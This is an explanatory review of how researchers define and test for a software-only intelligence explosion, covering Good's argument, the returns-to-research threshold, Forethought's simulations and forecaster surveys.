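# How researchers define a software-only intelligence explosion, and what evidence counts under each definition

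## What a software-only intelligence explosion is, and what a definition must settle

A software-only intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration in AI progress in which AI systems keep improving AI software while computing power stays the same. Researchers also call it a "software intelligence explosion" or "software-driven intelligence explosion". It is hypothetical, though part of the mechanism already exists. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

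Researchers broadly agree on this picture but disagree about the criteria for it. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems choose research experiments, contains a typical short definition: AI-driven improvements to AI software become self-sustaining, and capabilities advance rapidly even though physical computing power stays fixed. These are two separate conditions, since progress can sustain itself but be slow, or be rapid for a year and then fade. Researchers differ over whether an explosion must be rapid, self-sustaining or both.

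### Good's argument

The idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) spells out the repetition that Good left implicit. The first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than its builder.

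Every step in Good's argument could be true and there might still be no explosion. If successive machines score 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, with each gain half the previous one, every machine is better than the last but none reaches 2. Good gives no reason to think that the gains stay large, and he doesn't say how long each round takes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote his conclusion in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and answer that it may fail if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the loop.

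AI research has already used up some of its easy ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Each discovery can be made only once, and the next improvement takes more work.

### Software and computing power

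AI developers make progress by putting more computing power and data through existing methods or by finding better methods. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, with the extra scale enough to turn a program that mostly produced incoherent text into one that could hold a conversation and write working code. In this literature, software means everything except the hardware: the model's architecture, the algorithm that trains it, the data, the prompts, and the "scaffolding" of tools around the finished model. Chan and colleagues also count better research management.

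Researchers treat software separately because it can improve faster than hardware. New chips need design work and factories, so each cycle takes years, whereas a developer can use a better model in its own research almost immediately. Holding hardware fixed is an assumption made to isolate this faster loop. Forethought expects hardware to keep growing in reality, which would make an explosion more likely than the fixed-hardware case implies.

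Better software can make AI cheaper or more capable. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly did what GPT-3.5 had done, faster and more cheaply, whereas GPT-4 was a more capable system. The two kinds of improvement overlap, since a developer who learns to train models with less computing power can use the computing power saved to train a stronger model.

"Computing power" also needs dividing, because AI companies use it in three ways. Training compute goes into making the final model. Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas, mostly in training runs that never become products. Inference compute runs finished models, including any that work as automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. They found no data on how much AI companies spend on running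 models as researchers.

That missing number matters because inference compute sets the size of the automated workforce. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate how large that workforce could be. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives a workforce equal to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will cost no more to run than today's systems do. It doesn't cover whether such a workforce would have enough experimental compute to test its ideas, which is a separate dispute.

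"Fixed computing power" can mean several things. Tadepalli fixes the inference compute that runs automated researchers and leaves the other two uses of compute out of his model. Forethought fixes the total, so a company can finish training a model and then use the same chips to run many copies of it.

### The growth equation

Most of the models share one equation for how fast software improves:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

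A is the level of software. Authors often measure it as algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computing power needed for a given performance halves. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. dA/dt is the pace at which A rises. R is research effort. In the original version it is the number of researchers; later authors add AI labour and sometimes computing power. The constant δ converts effort into progress.

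The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. λ is below 1 when people working in parallel repeat one another's work and have to coordinate, which economists call "stepping on toes".

The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find, the "fishing-out" effect. Dividing both sides by A gives software's percentage growth rate, δ · R^λ / A^β, where R is research effort and A is accumulated progress. If β is zero, the same team improves software by the same percentage every year, but if β is above zero, that percentage shrinks as software gets better.

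Suppose that the number of researchers never changes and that software starts at A = 1, growing at a rate of 100 per cent a year. The equation then gives these times, in years, for each doubling:

| Software level | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 8 |

Software improves in every column, but when β is 1, the fourth doubling takes eight times as long as the first. To keep doublings at a steady rate in that column, a developer would have to double its research effort each time software doubles, assuming no research is duplicated. If λ were 0.5, it would have to quadruple its effort each time.

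The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones. Earlier growth models predicted that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that data from industrialised countries did not fit this prediction. The United States had more than five times as many scientists and engineers in research as in the early 1950s, without a matching rise in growth. In his modified model, steady long-run growth depends on a growing population, which keeps supplying more researchers.

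Direct evidence that ideas get harder to find came later. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms, and found that research productivity was falling sharply. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Sustaining that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

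Chip density doubled some twenty times over the period, at one doubling every two years or so, while the eighteenfold rise in researchers is only a little over four doublings. Ideas about chips did get harder to find, but the number of researchers needed rose far more slowly than the chips improved. Evidence that β is above zero therefore doesn't settle whether research effort grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty.

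AI makes R depend on A. A better chip adds little or nothing to the number of chip designers, but software that halves the compute needed to run an automated researcher lets the same hardware run twice as many. The workforce then grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research only if r, the returns to research, is above 1.

### Two measures of capability

A is hard to observe, so researchers often measure what finished models can do instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Tadepalli estimates that the time horizon of the leading models doubles every four to seven months, and Chan and colleagues put the doubling time at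 about three months since 2024.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. It puts models on one scale even when developers have tested them on different benchmarks.

Cunningham and colleagues call time horizon and the ECI the two common metrics and warn that both have flaws. Neither converts directly into A. A model whose time horizon doubles does not necessarily do twice as much research, and a one-point gain on the ECI does not correspond to a fixed number of researchers or a fixed amount of computing power saved.

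### The choices in a definition

Anyone who defines a software-only intelligence explosion has to say what stays fixed. Every definition holds hardware fixed, but they differ on human researchers. In Forethought's scenario, AI has replaced them, so their number no longer matters. Tadepalli assumes a constant number of them working alongside AI. Cunningham and colleagues fix every input that comes from outside the feedback loop, including human labour and training compute. They also model an economic loop, in which AI raises revenue and the revenue buys more chips. Acceleration from that loop may be just as real, but it isn't software-only because the hardware grows too.

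A definition must also specify what speeds up, because one kind of progress can accelerate without another. Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while capabilities did not, for example if models reached a ceiling on what they can do. AI could also become very good at optimising AI software and improve much less at other work. Ord points out that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes a growing number of workers of the same ability, which he would rather call a "labour explosion". Definitions can also differ in their unit of progress. The simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* compare software progress with the recent pace of all AI progress, including hardware, so "3 years of progress in 1 year" means six years of software progress in one.

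How a definition treats full automation has the largest effect on what evidence it needs. Forethought asks what happens once AI can do every task in AI research. The natural evidence is then the historical record of human researchers, which shows how much progress a given increase in effort produced. In Tadepalli's model, AI takes over a growing share of the tasks but never all of them, so he needs data on how quickly that share is growing. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the ability to automate research from its actual automation, since companies might go on employing people for research that AI could do.

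A definition must also settle what kind of test to apply. Some researchers set a mathematical condition, which can be stricter or looser. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that speeds up as technology improves. The two conditions coincide in Tadepalli's model, but not in general. Ord shows that if dA/dt equals A · log(A), progress eventually outruns every exponential but never becomes infinite at any date. He doubts that anyone in the field expects real infinities. If a model predicts infinite progress at some date, it must stop describing the world before then.

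Other authors judge an explosion by how much progress occurs in how short a time, and this test can give a different answer from the mathematical one. Forethought describes a case where software first doubles in a month and each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. Progress slows from the start, so the case fails any test of acceleration, but software still improves roughly thirtyfold in about ten months. At the six-month doubling time that Forethought took as the recent norm, the same improvement would take two and a half years. The pace is roughly that of all AI progress in 2025, hardware included. Chan and colleagues define an explosion by the amount of progress, but they also require self-sustaining acceleration. They leave a precise operational definition to future work.

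A test can also use an observed rate instead of a model. It then requires a baseline and access to information from inside AI companies.

The definitions in use combine these choices in five ways:

- Returns to research: once AI does all AI research on fixed hardware, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double the level of software.
- Compressed progress: advances that would otherwise take years must arrive within months or less.
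- Automation of tasks: AI must take over research tasks, and become cheaper to run on the tasks it already does, both fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research.
- Strength of the feedback loop: with outside inputs fixed, a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency must raise the pace of further improvement by more than 1 per cent.
- Measured speed-up: progress inside an AI company must run at a stated multiple of its earlier pace.

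## Defining it by returns to research

In their 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start from the point at which AI can do all AI research without people, and they hold hardware fixed from then on. On their definition, a software intelligence explosion follows if each doubling of software takes less than twice the research effort of the one before. Doublings can still get harder, as they expect, provided the effort required grows more slowly than the research workforce, which doubles each time software does.

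Full automation is a demanding standard here because the systems must be able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, at every stage from choosing the question to analysing the results. AI abilities are uneven, so systems that only just match people at the hardest tasks would probably be far better than people at many others.

Many copies of these systems could also run at once, because training a model takes much more computing power than running it. Forethought estimates that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies at 2025 scale, and many millions within a few years. The first such systems might need a lot of computing power to run. If each needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Efficiency gains would then reduce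 the computing needed, so the same chips could do the work of more experts.

### Where the test comes from

The test predates Forethought's paper. It comes from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), a study of how quickly AI might go from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them. Davidson compared a world where people do nearly all software research with one where AI does it and better software therefore enlarges the research workforce.

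Davidson asked how long the first doubling of software takes in the second world, and whether later doublings take more time or less. He called the result a "software singularity" if they take less time and a "software fizzle" if they take more. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the same threshold and credits Davidson with the term "software singularity". It also calls the two outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", names it takes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

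Knowing the returns to research answers only Davidson's second question. To answer the first, he made a rough count of researchers. If 20,000 good researchers double software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He guessed that by the time of full automation it would take 100 times as many, or 4 million. A tenth of the hardware from one very large training run could by then run 100 million AI researchers. Dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million researchers gives about two weeks for the first doubling. Davidson wrote "about a month" and told readers not to trust the exact numbers, because they leave out the time experiments take.

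### A model made of papers

Forethought explains the threshold with a toy model in which research consists of writing papers. Every AI researcher can do every research task, all are equally productive, and their productivity stays constant. The papers reduce the compute needed to run each researcher, so the same hardware can run more of them. The model starts with one researcher, who writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers.

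What happens next depends on how many papers the later doublings need. The number could triple each time, double each time, or rise by only half:

| Doubling | Researchers | Papers (tripling) | Months | Papers (doubling) | Months | Papers (rising by half) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.125 |
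| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 16 | 2 | 6.75 | 0.84 |

Research gets harder in all three cases, because each doubling of software takes more papers than the last. If the number of papers needed triples each time, twice as many researchers face three times the work, so each doubling takes 50 per cent longer than the one before and progress keeps slowing. If the number doubles, the workforce grows as fast as the workload, so each doubling takes the same time and software improves exponentially. If the number rises by half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

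In the last case, the sum 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … approaches 8, so infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. By month seven the model would have completed seven doublings, a 128-fold improvement, and all the rest would finish in the final month. No real system can do this, so at some point the number of papers needed for each doubling must start to rise by more than half.

### Deriving the threshold

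The growth equation, dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β), gives the same result without papers. Under full automation, research effort is the amount of computing power that runs AI researchers, c, multiplied by the research that each unit of it supports. If A measures that second quantity, then R = c · A. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · c^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

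growth rate = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Only A changes over time, so as software improves, the growth rate rises if λ > β, stays constant if λ = β, and falls if λ < β. The condition for acceleration, λ > β, is the same as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

In this model, acceleration always ends in a finite-time singularity. If the growth rate starts at g, progress becomes infinite after 1/((λ − β) · g) years. With g at 100 per cent a year and λ − β at 0.5, this takes two years.

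Computing power appears only in the constant. A company with more chips goes through the same sequence of doublings faster, but extra chips can't turn a fizzle into an explosion unless their number keeps growing. Epoch AI therefore calls the fixed-hardware case conservative. It also warns that R = c · A includes thinking as the only input to research, which overstates the case for a singularity if better software doesn't reduce the computing power that experiments need.

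More intuitively, r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, counting all the research the field has ever done. If r is 1, the next doubling of software takes as much research as the field has done so far. If r is 0.7, it takes 1.69 times as much, and if r is 3, about a quarter as much.

Davidson used this reading to prove that the threshold is r = 1. Suppose that 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the cumulative total of research. Software has then improved by a factor of 2^r, so the same hardware can run 1,000 · 2^r researchers. Doubling the total again takes twice as much work. If r is exactly 1, 2,000 researchers do that work in another year. If r is above 1, there are more than 2,000 researchers, and they finish sooner.

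Researchers define r differently. Davidson's r leaves out duplicated effort and equals 1/β, so his full condition is r · λ > 1. Epoch AI includes λ in its definition, r = λ/β. Both conditions amount to λ/β > 1. Davidson points out that nobody needs to know λ separately to apply the condition, because analysts can infer λ/β from historical data on research and progress. An analyst who assumes more duplication, and therefore a smaller λ, has to infer a smaller β from the same data, which leaves λ/β unchanged.

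### How quickly the doublings shorten

If researchers never duplicate one another's work, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, so the time it takes changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1). In the toy model, r is about 0.63 when the papers triple and about 1.71 when they rise by half. With a first doubling of one month, other values of r give:

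| r | Research for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Time until modelled progress is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 100 days | never |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 30 days | never |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 19 days | 9.2 months |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 8 days | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 5 days | 2.7 months |

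The first row is Forethought's case of a thirtyfold improvement that slows from the start. In Forethought's other example, with r at 3, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before it, however high r is, because the workforce has only doubled.

Duplicated effort makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual. With λ below 1, the exponent becomes λ · (1/r − 1), where r again means λ/β. If λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 79 per cent as long as the last when r is 3, instead of 63 per cent, and 16 per cent longer than the last when r is 0.7, instead of 35 per cent. Forethought's figures leave this out, so they make both an explosion and a fizzle look more abrupt than the full equation would.

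The first doubling of one month is only an illustration, and the timeline depends heavily on it. If r were 1.2 but the first doubling took ten years, the second would take just under nine, and the model would not reach infinity until about seven decades after that. This would still count as an explosion on the r test alone. Davidson similarly wrote that a software singularity doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff, because each doubling need only be slightly quicker than the last. Forethought bases its case that progress would be fast as well as accelerating on the size of the automated workforce, which is a separate argument with its own evidence.

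### What r has going for it

A major advantage of r is that researchers can estimate it now, before any AI system has automated all of AI research. It relates research effort to progress, whether people supply most of the effort, as they do today, or AI supplies it, as it would after full automation. If the difficulty of finding ideas depends on the ideas themselves and not on who is looking, estimates based on human research should also apply to AI research. A rough estimate needs only two growth rates. If research effort doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2. Published estimates for software fall on both sides of 1.

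The relevant evidence is therefore historical. It compares the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance with growth in the number of researchers or in research spending. Evidence from other technologies also counts, because the model assumes that each doubling of cumulative work brings a fixed number of doublings in performance, a pattern that should hold widely. Forethought gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. If a field contains many independent problems whose difficulty varies over orders of magnitude, researchers solve the easy ones first and then have to keep multiplying their effort to solve problems at the same rate. If each solution also improves the technology by a certain percentage, exponential growth in effort produces exponential growth in performance.

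Forethought supports the theory with "experience curves". For decades, the cost of transistors and of solar panels fell by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. This is suggestive, but the curves track cumulative production rather than cumulative research, which is what r concerns. Eth and Davidson say that most of their support for the pattern is indirect or speculative, and they list the pattern among the assumptions most likely to overturn their analysis if wrong.

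The derivation needs data on runtime efficiency, because the compute needed to run a model determines how many AI researchers fit on the hardware. Much of the available data instead covers the compute needed to train a model, or the number of examples it needs to learn from. Epoch AI warns that r = 1 has no exact significance for those measures. Forethought replies that training and runtime efficiency have tended to improve together. In image recognition, OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months and runtime efficiency every 15. That evidence covers one field over a few years, so training efficiency is only a reasonable stand-in for runtime efficiency.

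Most news about AI and research has no direct bearing on r. If a company announced that AI had taken over nine-tenths of its research tasks and doubled its researchers' output, that would be evidence about how soon full automation might come, but it would not narrow down the value of r. Present-day AI help can even distort estimates of r. An analyst who counts only human researchers while AI does more and more of the work will underestimate the growth in research effort and therefore overestimate r.

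The restriction to full automation matters because the threshold is higher before then. Davidson modelled the transition by writing research effort as L^(1−f) · C^f, where L is human labour, C is AI labour and f is the share of tasks that AI does. If L, f and the hardware are constant, growth accelerates only if f · r is above 1. When AI does half the tasks, r has to be above 2, and when it does nine-tenths, above 1.11. This version of his model ignores bottlenecks, which would raise the threshold further. An r of 1.5 would therefore produce an explosion after full automation, but growth would slow in a laboratory where AI's share of tasks stayed at half. A rising share also adds acceleration, and some researchers base their definition on that effect.

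### Many weak researchers or one strong one

The toy model ends with an enormous number of researchers, none of them better than the first, which is why Ord suggested the name "labour explosion". A thousand copies of a researcher who can't see how to solve a problem may all fail where one better researcher would succeed. If progress in AI comes mainly from better ideas, a model that only counts researchers may leave out the most important part.

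Forethought answers by defining the unit of software so that the same derivation still applies. Running twice as many copies of the same AI counts as one doubling, and so does a capability gain that increases AI's research output by as much as doubling the copies would. A therefore covers better researchers as well as more of them.

This conversion works as algebra, but it defines A by its effect on automated research, and before full automation there is no such effect to measure. Eth and Davidson concede that the unit is "murkier" in that period, and all the data come from it. The historical record mostly tracks efficiency, so an estimate of r based on it leaves out capability gains. Forethought thinks that including them might double r, but nobody can yet check that guess against a measurement. The conversion also fails for any problem that a better researcher can solve but no number of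 weaker ones can. No number of copies would equal that kind of gain, so the model would understate it.

Speed causes a milder version of the problem. Davidson compared a thousand people who each work for a year with a single AI that does a thousand years of thinking in the same time. The AI has nobody to coordinate with and never repeats a colleague's work. With λ at about two-thirds, his best guess, the thousand people achieve as much as a hundred would if they duplicated nothing. The AI achieves ten times as much, even though both would be counted as a thousand researcher-years.

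### Why returns must fall

A fixed set of chips can do only so much, however good the software. At that limit, no amount of research produces another doubling, so r is zero. If r is above 1 at full automation, it must pass through 1 on the way down, and from about then each doubling takes longer than the last. An explosion on this definition therefore ends eventually, and the infinities in the model come from holding r constant for too long.

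How long the phase lasts depends on how far away the limit is and how r declines on the way there. Davidson assumed that r falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement. If r starts at 2 and the limit is a millionfold improvement away, r reaches 1 after a thousandfold improvement, which is three of the six tenfold steps to the limit. No data support this assumption. With the same starting value and limit, a steeper early fall would end the acceleration sooner.

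Nobody knows where the limit is. Forethought gives two reasons to think it is well above the first fully automated systems. Humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and there is no reason to think they are near the cleverest possible. Training those first systems will also probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, so a more efficient way to learn exists. Both reasons suggest that there is room for improvement, but r also depends on how much research that improvement would take, which they don't address.

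Because r declines, the date of full automation also matters, although the equation doesn't include it. Until that date, human researchers keep using up the easier improvements. The earlier AI takes over the research, the more of those improvements are left and the more likely r is to still be above 1, so Forethought considers an explosion more likely if automation comes early. An estimate of r from today's data can't show on its own whether an explosion will happen, because the relevant value is r at the time AI takes over.

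## Defining it by how much progress is compressed into how little time

Some researchers define an explosion by its size and speed, because knowing that r is above 1 doesn't help a government work out whether it has a month or a decade to react. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, August 2025) gives a probability of about 60 per cent that software alone would deliver more than three years' worth of AI progress, at the recent pace, within one year of full automation, and about 20 per cent for more than ten years' worth. For the same amounts within four months, the probabilities are about 40 and 10 per cent.

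About three years passed between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and about three more before OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The forecast applies only if AI has already automated AI research and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and accounts for half of all AI progress. A year of overall progress is then equivalent to eight software doublings. Compressing three years of progress into one would take 24 doublings, six times the recent pace of software. Compressing ten years into one would take 80 doublings, twenty times that pace.

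The three-month figure depends partly on how progress is measured. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halves every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run. They then halve it to three because a more capable researcher is more useful than a second copy of the old one.

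### The simulation and its four inputs

The simulation starts at full automation, with computing power fixed. After each doubling of software, a formula gives the length of the next:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p · (1/r − 1))

This is the rule from the returns-to-research test, with p in place of λ. Research now needs experiments as well as thought, and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow, so extra researchers add less than they otherwise would. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply λ by α, the weight of thinking as an input to research, so p = λ · α and r = λ · α / β. The threshold is still r = 1, and r again falls in equal steps to zero as software approaches its limit.

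They ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the returns to adding researchers in parallel | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The **initial speed-up** depends on how many AI researchers a company can run and how fast they think. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems of equal ability replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much thinking. Nobody has observed such a workforce, so the evidence consists of opinions and a formula. Five AI researchers in a survey guessed that such a workforce would speed up overall progress between 2 and 20 times, with an average of 5. If software accounts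 for half of progress, that average implies a tenfold speed-up of software. When asked about separate sources of gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the researchers gave answers that implied a 28-fold speed-up. Another estimate, based on how much researchers thought a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them down, was 21-fold.

The formula gives a 15-fold increase in the pace of progress. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure, a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easier gains.

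Under this definition, unlike under the r test, the number of AI copies affects whether progress counts as an intelligence explosion. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times as many copies only double the pace, so the hundredfold uncertainty in Chan and colleagues' estimate of the automated workforce becomes a fourfold uncertainty in the initial speed-up.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r, the returns to research, starts from 1.4, Epoch AI's figure for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after training. They then lower it to 3 because the supply of experimental compute stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer pick the easy improvements that each new scale of hardware brings, and to 1.2 because r will fall as software improves between now and full automation. The result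 is close to the starting point only because large guesses upwards and downwards nearly cancel out. Their range runs from a third of the median to three times it, which puts nearly 60 per cent of the probability above 1.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the ceiling by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that the brain performs about 10^24 computing operations over a lifetime of learning, and that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28, ten thousand times as many. Allowing for error, they put the gap at two to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

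Human learning is inefficient too. A brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in perhaps 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, at one a second. That is one piece of data for every 100,000 synapses, whereas a rule of thumb for language models is to use about twenty for every adjustable parameter. If the rule held for brains, correcting the ratio would make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. People also spend much of their time learning things irrelevant to their work, often from poor materials, and they have to coordinate through language. Multiplying the possible gains from these and other sources gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper figure to 10 orders of magnitude because they may have counted some gains twice.

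Adding the two gaps gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Hardware and software together have recently improved AI by about one order of magnitude a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress. They call the estimate a "massive remaining uncertainty", and no recorded gain comes near it. The largest that Epoch AI reports is a hundredfold reduction over three years in the computing power needed to match GPT-2. That figure is for reaching a fixed level of performance, though, while the ceiling concerns how much more developers can get from a fixed amount of computing power. The historical record therefore doesn't refute the estimate, but it gives little support to the upper end.

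**Parallel researchers.** With p at 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 23 per cent. A low p, like a low λ, makes acceleration gentler. If p is 0.3 and r is 2.5, software has to double five or six times before its pace doubles once. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report arguing that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even with millions of virtual researchers. These limits matter more for a test with a deadline than for the r test.

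### What drives the percentages

The three-year test requires software to progress at an average of six times its recent pace, and the median initial speed-up is eight times. A company at the median would therefore pass without accelerating, as long as progress didn't slow down much during the year. The ten-year test requires an average of twenty times the recent pace. Only about a sixth of the simulations start at that speed or faster, and most of the others would have to accelerate a lot to pass. In 40 per cent of simulations, the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away, so those simulations fail regardless of the other inputs.

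Davidson and Houlden tried two variations. In the first, some software gains go into shortening training runs, since a company has to retrain its models to benefit from better methods. This barely changed the results. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, and the simulation starts earlier, with a higher r and a more distant ceiling. The probability of three years' progress in one year stayed at about 60 per cent, but the probability of ten years' progress in one year rose from 17 to 32 per cent. They say their conclusion holds in both variations, which is generous for the ten-year test, since the probability nearly doubled.

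They also warn against trusting the exact numbers. The simulation can't represent a radically new approach to AI, or a halt in progress soon after full automation, so it probably understates the chance of both very large and very small explosions.

### Where this definition and the r test disagree

The simulation's formula can show how far the two definitions diverge. These three cases all use the median p of 0.3 and let r fall as software approaches its ceiling. To pass the three-year test, software must double 24 times within 12 months.

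| r at the start | Initial speed-up | Ceiling, in years of progress | First doubling | 24th doubling | Time for 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24 | 11 | 4 days | 31 days | 8.9 months |
| 1.2 | 6 | 11 | 15 days | 13 days | 9.8 months |
| 1.2 | 6 | 6 | 15 days | 27 days | 12.4 months |

When r is 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, and by the 24th the pace has fallen to an eighth of its starting value. This counts as a fizzle under the r test, but progress starts so fast that software still delivers three years' worth in under nine months.

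If r starts at 1.2, with a sixfold speed-up and a ceiling six years away, progress accelerates at first. But r falls to 1 after eight doublings, later doublings take longer, and the company misses the deadline by about 12 days. This scenario is an explosion under the r test but not under the three-year test. If the ceiling were 11 years away and nothing else changed, it would pass the three-year test too.

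If software has only two and a half years of progress left before it reaches its ceiling, a pass is impossible. Only 20 doublings remain, so even an r of 3 and a 32-fold initial speed-up can't produce the required 24. Davidson and Houlden consider a ceiling that close unlikely, since their range starts at six years.

The 12-day miss also shows how arbitrary a deadline is. Nobody living through three years' worth of progress would notice whether it took 12 months or 12.4. A size test is more useful when its author gives probabilities for several sizes and periods, as Davidson and Houlden do.

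### Looser wording and a survey of forecasters

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan et al., GovAI, September 2026) describes an explosion in which "years of AI progress are compressed into months or less". Its authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, so the description has support from both prominent critics of the AI companies and people who run them.

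This wording is easier to agree on because it is loose. Two years of progress in eleven months would be little more than double the normal pace, while ten years in one month would be 120 times it, and both fit the description. The argument behind it rests on the size of the automated workforce, which GovAI compares with the mere thousands of people who now work on the most advanced AI. Under the formula above, that size is evidence for a large initial speed-up, but not for how long the speed-up would last.

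A year earlier, in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) had asked forecasters a much more exact question about "effective compute", which combines hardware and software in one number. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. The forecasters gave the probability of a threefold acceleration, meaning that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

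Eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting gave a median of 20 per cent. Ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting other subjects, gave 8 per cent. Both groups thought that hardware growth was unlikely to accelerate much, and that improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to accelerate.

METR then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, but the experts' barely changed, to 20.5 per cent. Supposing instead that AI had beaten people at day-long research tasks made little difference to either group's forecasts, partly because many already expected this to happen by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers,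 but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

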